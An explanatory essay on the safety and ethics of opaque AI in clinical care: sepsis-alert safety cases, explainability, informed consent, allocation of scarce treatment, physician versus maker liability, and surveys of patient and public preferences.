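Habli and colleagues use the example of the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 facts from the patient's record and gives new advice every four hours. They identified several hazards by thinking about its design. Electronic records leave out some of the fluid patients lose, so the system might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. It also bases its advice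 only on the patient's current state, so it could recommend a sudden change of dose that doctors would normally avoid.

A test of average accuracy might miss both hazards, and so might an attribution. The missing fluid isn't among the inputs, so an attribution couldn't assign it any credit. Engineers have to ask what could harm a patient and then look for evidence about each possibility.

Habli and colleagues add that a safety case has to cover the clinician as well as the software. The system adds little if doctors work out every dose themselves, but doctors who accept its advice blindly provide no protection against its mistakes. The case also has to change over time, because new treatments and the system's own influence on staff can undermine its assumptions.

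McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) write in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that explanations can reveal, before deployment, differences between models that accuracy figures don't show. Jia and colleagues had built two neural networks to predict when intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator. Both were about 87% accurate, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94. Attributions suggested that one relied more on age and gender, while the other relied more on the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's settings, which doctors would normally consider.

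McDermid and colleagues think regulators should see this information, but they warn that ignoring age or gender does not make a model fair. The attributions are also not enough to choose a network, because they show only that one looks more plausible to doctors. The hospital could change a patient's recorded age to see whether the prediction changes, and then test both networks on patients from elsewhere.

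During use, an explanation can help a clinician decide whether to act on a prediction. But the trials of heatmaps give little reason to assume that clinicians will catch errors this way, so a safety case should not rely on them to do so without measurements from the ward. Explanations may be more useful to the people who monitor the system. For example, if one input suddenly began to dominate the attributions, they could check whether a laboratory had changed its units.

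After an incident, investigators need to know why the model gave a particular output. If a patient died of sepsis and no alert went off, they could rerun the model with altered inputs to find out whether one missing blood test had kept the score below the threshold. They could do this only if the hospital had saved the inputs and the exact version of the model. The result would explain only the model's part in the death. McDermid and colleagues stress that people still have to justify the decisions they made when they built and approved the system.

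### A short safety case for a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital much like Michigan's wants to use the second version of Epic's model. The hospital's main claim might be that the alert is acceptably safe as an extra prompt for nurses to examine adult patients, provided that staff continue their usual checks for sepsis. The table breaks this claim into smaller ones, using the Michigan results from Wong and colleagues.

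| Claim | Evidence so far | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The alert comes early enough to help | For cases it caught, a median of about 7 hours before clinicians acted | Results from this hospital |
| It detects illness and not just staff suspicion | AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 when scores after clinicians' first orders were left out | Attributions to identify influential treatment orders, then a test without those inputs |
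| It works for different groups | No major unexplained differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity | Results for other groups, such as cancer patients |
| Staff can handle the false alarms | About 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases | A record of which alerts nurses dismiss and what happens to those patients |
| Patients do better | No outcome study of this version | A randomised comparison like MetroHealth's |

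It is essential that staff continue their usual checks. At Michigan, about 30 in 100 patients with sepsis met the criteria within their first hour, before the model had the blood count it needs for a reliable score. If it caught 60% of the other 70, it would warn staff about 42 of the 100. A nurse who took the lack of a warning as reassurance could miss the remaining 58.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital that opened a cancer unit would therefore have to test the model again, even if the software had not changed.

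The hospital could first record scores without showing them to staff, which would fill some of the gaps without exposing patients to bad advice. It could then introduce the alert on randomly chosen wards, but it should decide beforehand what result would make it switch the alert off. If patients did no better, good attributions and a high AUC would not justify keeping the alert, because about seven in eight of the patients nurses examined in response to it would not have sepsis.

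## What patients are owed when AI informs their care

Ethicists could object to an opaque model even if a hospital had completed a safety case and shown that patients do better with it. They argue that patients are owed more than accurate predictions: they should be able to make an informed choice about treatment and get answers to their questions, and someone should be held responsible for mistakes. If there isn't enough treatment for everyone, patients are also owed a fair process for deciding who gets it.

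### Informed consent

Doctors need a patient's informed consent for most treatments. Critics of opaque models doubt that a patient can give it when nobody can explain why the model recommends the treatment. Blackman and Veerapen quote an argument that patients need to know which facts about them most influenced the model's recommendation, because otherwise they cannot weigh that recommendation against their own values.

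The usual reply is that consent requires patients to know a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, but has never required them to know how it works. The leaflet in a box of tablets lists the side effects, and few people think a patient must also understand the drug's chemistry.

Suppose a model estimates that chemotherapy would cut a woman's chance of her cancer returning from 20% to 12%, and that 5 in 100 patients have serious side effects. She can compare an 8-in-100 chance of benefit with a 5-in-100 chance of serious harm without knowing how the model reached its estimate. But she needs to know whether the estimate is accurate for women like her, and she would learn more about that from tests of the model than from a list of the inputs that most influenced the estimate.

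The reply is less convincing when a model recommends a treatment, because a recommendation depends on a goal as well as a prediction. Chan cites the ethicist Rosalind McDougall's concern that a model might rank treatments by how long patients live, even if the patient being treated would accept a shorter life with less suffering. Suppose one drug gives patients an average of 14 months with constant nausea, and another gives 11 months with few side effects. A model that maximises survival will recommend the first. To disagree, the patient needs to know what the model maximises and that the second drug exists, but she doesn't need to know the model's weights.

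Chan accepts that a doctor with a list of the options could roughly describe the drawbacks of each. But he thinks patients would still struggle to choose without knowing why the model favours one option or how it predicted the chance of success. He also doubts that a standard set of explanations would help everyone, since one patient may care most about staying clear-headed and another about being able to have sex. This difference in priorities seems a better argument for a long conversation with the doctor than for an explanation of the model.

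### Diagnoses without a known cause

Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI with two kinds of diagnosis that doctors already make. In an idiopathic diagnosis, the doctor can name the condition but not its cause, as with most high blood pressure. In a diagnosis of exclusion, the doctor settles on a condition because tests have ruled out the others. Patients consent to treatment after both kinds of diagnosis. Blackman and Veerapen found no objection to this in the literature on AI explainability, so they suspect a double standard.

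An idiopathic diagnosis differs from an opaque model's diagnosis because the doctor can still show the patient evidence of the condition. A patient with high blood pressure may not know why it is high, but the doctor can show them the readings. If an opaque model flags early cancer on a scan and the doctor can't see it, the patient doesn't know why anyone believes they have cancer. A diagnosis of exclusion is closer to the model's, because no test confirms it directly, but the doctor can still list the conditions the tests ruled out, and the patient can ask whether anyone considered another one.

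Blackman and Veerapen could answer that doctors rarely have to rely on the model alone. If a biopsy confirms the cancer, the patient has a reason independent of the model to believe the diagnosis. The gap therefore matters mainly for outputs that nobody can confirm in time, such as a prediction that the cancer will return within five years.

Another difference, which Carissa Véliz and colleagues point out in a passage quoted by Pierce and colleagues, is that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, but "how algorithms work depends on us". Nobody chose to make the cause of high blood pressure obscure, but a company may have chosen an opaque model when an interpretable one would have worked as well. A patient could reasonably object to that choice, even if they accept not knowing things that nobody can explain.

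### Explaining as part of care

Chan's main claim is that doctors cannot treat patients effectively and with respect for their dignity and autonomy unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. He bases this partly on the American Medical Association's code of ethics, which gives patients a right to ask questions about their health and treatment and to get answers.

Chan's main example is an upsetting diagnosis. Some patients deny bad news to cope, but others deny it because they lack information, and an explanation may persuade them to accept treatment. Chan also thinks patients have more dignity if they understand how the doctor reached the diagnosis. That would be a reason to explain it even if explanations had no effect on anyone's health.

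He adds that a doctor who wants to relieve a treatment's side effects may need to know roughly how the treatment works, to avoid undermining it. This is true, but it doesn't count against opaque models, because a doctor can look up how a chemotherapy drug works no matter who or what recommended it.

One piece of research Chan cites partly supports the other side. It reports that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits not knowing an answer and promises to investigate than in one who dismisses the question. A doctor could respectfully tell a patient that nobody knows exactly why the model gave a 30% risk, then explain how often such estimates have been right. But if the model is opaque, the doctor may be unable to keep a promise to find out more.

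Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients vary widely in how much detail they want, and that no patient could reasonably refuse to trust a doctor who can't give a perfect causal explanation. Chan asks for much less than a perfect explanation, saying that doctors probably can't answer every question but should give informative answers to some of the important ones.

Chan's argument gives little support to explanations that may be unfaithful. A doctor who shows a patient a heatmap that has almost nothing to do with the model's answer misleads the patient, even though the patient may feel respected. A doctor can more easily meet Chan's standard by using an interpretable model or by giving independent reasons for the diagnosis.

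Chan's two exceptions cover outputs the doctor can confirm independently and patients in desperate situations who give informed consent. But if a dying patient may give up an explanation for a better chance of survival, it is hard to see why a patient with a moderately serious illness should not be free to do the same. Chan thinks the benefit must significantly outweigh the loss, but patients who know how accurate the model is can often judge that for themselves. Respect for autonomy may then be a reason to offer them the opaque model and let them refuse it.

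### Fairness when treatment is scarce

A patient who accepts an opaque recommendation mostly risks their own health. When patients compete for treatment, the model's output also affects those who miss out. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *“Just” accuracy?* that this makes explanations much more important.

They agree with London that accuracy comes first if the only aim is to get the best results from a limited supply. But they think a fair allocation also depends on the process. They use a standard called accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels defended as a way to set priorities in healthcare. It requires decision-makers to publish their reasons and give people a way to have decisions revised.

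The main example is liver transplants. For about 20 years, most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a formula called MELD that combines three measurements from the patient. MELD includes nothing about the donor, so a liver in poor condition may go to a patient who will then need another, while a good one may go to someone who will die with it still working. A British system therefore uses 28 facts, seven about the donor and 21 about the patient. It is harder to follow than MELD, but people can still work out how much each fact counts.

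Neural networks may better predict who will survive a transplant, but they don't show how much each fact about a patient counted. Even if their designers leave out a patient's address, occupation and ethnicity, the network may infer these details from a combination of medical facts. Rueda and colleagues object that a patient could die after a liver goes to someone else, and nobody could check whether the network had inferred those details.

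Blackman and Veerapen quote the reply that fairness in healthcare has never required people to know how medical tools work. According to this reply, fairness requires good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, and an institution can provide both while using an opaque tool. Rueda and colleagues partly agree. They recommend that a hospital with an opaque model explain why it adopted the model, what the designers did about bias and which ethical principles guide the allocation. They also want staff to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the prediction. They think these measures only partly satisfy the demand for explanation.

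### Two patients and one bed

A hypothetical case shows how useful these institutional reasons can be. Patients A and B both have severe pneumonia, and the hospital has one free intensive-care bed. Under its published rule, the hospital gives the bed to the patient whose chance of survival would rise more with intensive care. An opaque model makes the estimates in the first two rows of the table.

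| | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, who has asthma | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Patient B | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Patient A, with asthma deleted from the record | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

The bed goes to B. A's family can read the rule and argue that it should favour younger patients, or sicker ones. They can check whether the hospital gave the model the right facts about A and whether staff applied the rule properly. The hospital can answer all of these challenges without explaining the model.

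But the model may have learned the same asthma pattern as the pneumonia models of the 1990s. If so, the 90% is too high and A needs the bed more than the estimate suggests. The family would not learn this from the rule or the model's overall accuracy. With an interpretable model, anyone could see that asthma raised the estimate.

The hospital could also find the problem in the opaque model by running it again without the asthma, as in the last row. A's gain becomes 25 points, which would be enough to get the bed. This doesn't prove that A should have the bed, but it gives the family something specific to dispute. A counterfactual can make an opaque allocation easier to contest if someone thinks to test the right fact.

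An appeal would probably come too late for A, because the hospital can't leave the bed empty while a committee meets. It could still help later patients. The best time to look for such a pattern is before the hospital uses the model, and this is easier if people can read the model.

Insisting on an interpretable model could also lead to more deaths. Suppose it chose the wrong patient for five more of every 100 beds than the opaque model did, and each wrong choice lowered the expected number of survivors by 0.2. On average, one more person would die for every 100 beds allocated. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that patients could fairly complain about this too. If the two models were equally accurate, as interpretable and opaque models often have been on patient records, the hospital could have a fair process without the extra deaths.

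Rueda and colleagues are less worried about opaque models that only decide the order in which patients get beds, if everyone gets one eventually. They apply the same reasoning to three livers and three suitable patients. This distinction between ordering patients and refusing them works better for patients who can safely wait than for patients A and B. A patient with severe pneumonia may die during a delay of several hours, so being second in the queue could amount to a refusal.

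### Whether a doctor can answer for opaque advice

If a model's advice harms a patient, the patient or the family may want to know who is responsible. Blackman and Veerapen quote one critic who asks how we can hold people ultimately responsible while depriving them of the knowledge they need to meet that responsibility. Another critic they quote imagines a court case in which a doctor who followed an opaque model can say only that its output seemed reasonable, and the patient's lawyer replies that the injury proves it was not.

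Blackman and Veerapen answer that good decisions can have bad outcomes, so an injury doesn't prove negligence. They think the doctor's culpability depends on whether the decision process was reasonable and met the standard of care. One author they quote suggests that following a wrong prediction breaches that standard only if the reasons to depart from the prediction were obvious enough to a professional. Suppose a model advises sending a patient home. If the patient is confused and breathing 35 times a minute, the doctor should override the model, whether or not the advice comes with an explanation. If nothing in the examination or the record contradicts the advice, following it may be reasonable even if the patient later dies.

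By that standard, explanations could make doctors more liable. If a heatmap highlights a patient's bones instead of the lungs, as one did in the trial with deliberately biased models, a lawyer could argue that the warning was on the screen. Yet heatmaps did not significantly help clinicians avoid being misled by those models, so explanations might expose doctors to more blame without making them much better able to prevent errors.

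Blackman and Veerapen also quote a thought experiment in which two patients suffer the same harm from the same kind of faulty prediction, but only one patient's doctor had an interpretable model. If that doctor deserves more blame, interpretability must be relevant to accountability. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that doctors should avoid opaque models, because makers and hospitals could take on more of the responsibility for them.

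Courts may have less use for explanations than critics expect. According to another argument in the review, expert witnesses would want the model's parameters, its training and validation records and its regulatory approval, and might run their own audit. For this they would need disclosure from the maker, which an attribution on the doctor's screen could not replace.

### Who should be liable

American doctors' groups have objected for several years to how much responsibility falls on doctors. A US anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to a summary by the American Medical Association. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the association's president, complained that if an algorithm discriminates against a patient, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now", Law360 reported. The liability he described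 sounds stricter than a duty to make reasonable efforts. But he had a point about what doctors can do, because discrimination may be visible only across hundreds of patients, and one doctor sees a small share of them.

Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) says doctors are in a "no-win" position because they are accountable for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. In comments on the federal government's AI action plan, the AMA supported limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that AMA delegates have adopted a policy of working towards standards for validation, transparency and explainability in decision support. The two aims may conflict, because the more a doctor can understand about a model's advice, the weaker the case for excusing the doctor who follows it.

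The dispute reached the FDA when it asked for comments on generative AI devices, such as products built on language models. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) describes a similar call for manufacturer accountability from a telehealth group. Hospitals and medical groups had taken the same position in an earlier consultation, telling the FDA that monitoring AI devices was the manufacturers' job, according to MedTech Dive.

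According to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the FDA's discussion paper does not place monitoring entirely on developers and mentions healthcare institutions, payers and standards bodies as others who might help.

The providers' argument is sound for faults that arise during development, though they have an obvious interest in shifting responsibility. A hospital usually can't inspect the training data of a commercial language model, and it can't retrain the model. The argument is weaker for faults that depend on how a hospital uses a product. The hospital decides which patients to use the product for and how staff respond, and it often sets the alert threshold. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, so Epic could not have chosen one threshold for all of them.

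The FDA could also grant the request without settling who pays when a patient is injured. It can require makers to test and monitor their devices, but American courts decide malpractice claims, mostly under state law. A doctor could still be negligent for following obviously wrong advice, even if the maker had not tested the device properly.

### What patients and the public want

Rueda and colleagues discuss two studies that asked people to choose between accuracy and explanation. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that people wanted AI to be both accurate and interpretable, but tended to give up interpretability when they had to choose in high-stakes situations, such as allocating scarce medical treatments. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues used citizens' juries, in which members of the public deliberate before giving their views. Most jurors preferred accuracy to explanation for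 kidney transplants, but they put explanation first in criminal justice.

These results are awkward for Rueda and colleagues, who use organ transplants as their example of a decision that requires explanation. They accept that people should not overestimate the value of explanation when it reduces accuracy, but add that a vote can't settle an ethical dispute. The people in such studies also choose before they know whether they would win or lose, and a patient who has just been refused a kidney might care more about the reasons.

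The workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, which Bjelogrlic and colleagues reported in November 2026, seem at first to suggest the opposite. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five roles. The average rose from roughly 6.5 for a public chatbot that answers questions about symptoms to more than 7.7 for a system that recommends treatment. Summarising documents for clinicians, triage and diagnosis came in between. Perceived risk followed a slightly different order and was highest for triage.

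Most participants worked in healthcare or hospital administration. The original panel of 31 volunteers included 11 health professionals, 11 other staff such as software developers and administrators, three medical students, and only six patients, caregivers or parents. Attendance ranged from 20 to 29. Individual ratings varied by much more than the rise of about 1.2 points, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues warn against generalising from a single hospital.

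The Geneva results are consistent with the two earlier studies, because participants did not have to give up any accuracy for transparency. They also used "transparency" to cover human review, the sources of the training data and the model's confidence, as well as the reasons for an output. When they were asked to rank these safeguards regardless of feasibility, 68% considered an explanation of the deciding factors essential, a smaller share than considered human review essential. The same share, 68%, considered documentation of the training data essential, so participants did not value explanations of outputs above disclosure about the system.

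The patient advocate Cordovano told the FDA's digital health advisers that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know if AI played a part in decisions or communications about their care, MedTech Dive reports. The advisers agreed that telling patients might be important for generative AI. A hospital could do this with any model, opaque or not, but staff and patients may disagree about how. The Geneva participants, most of whom were not there as patients, rejected a proposal to record AI's involvement in the patient's prescription or care plan.
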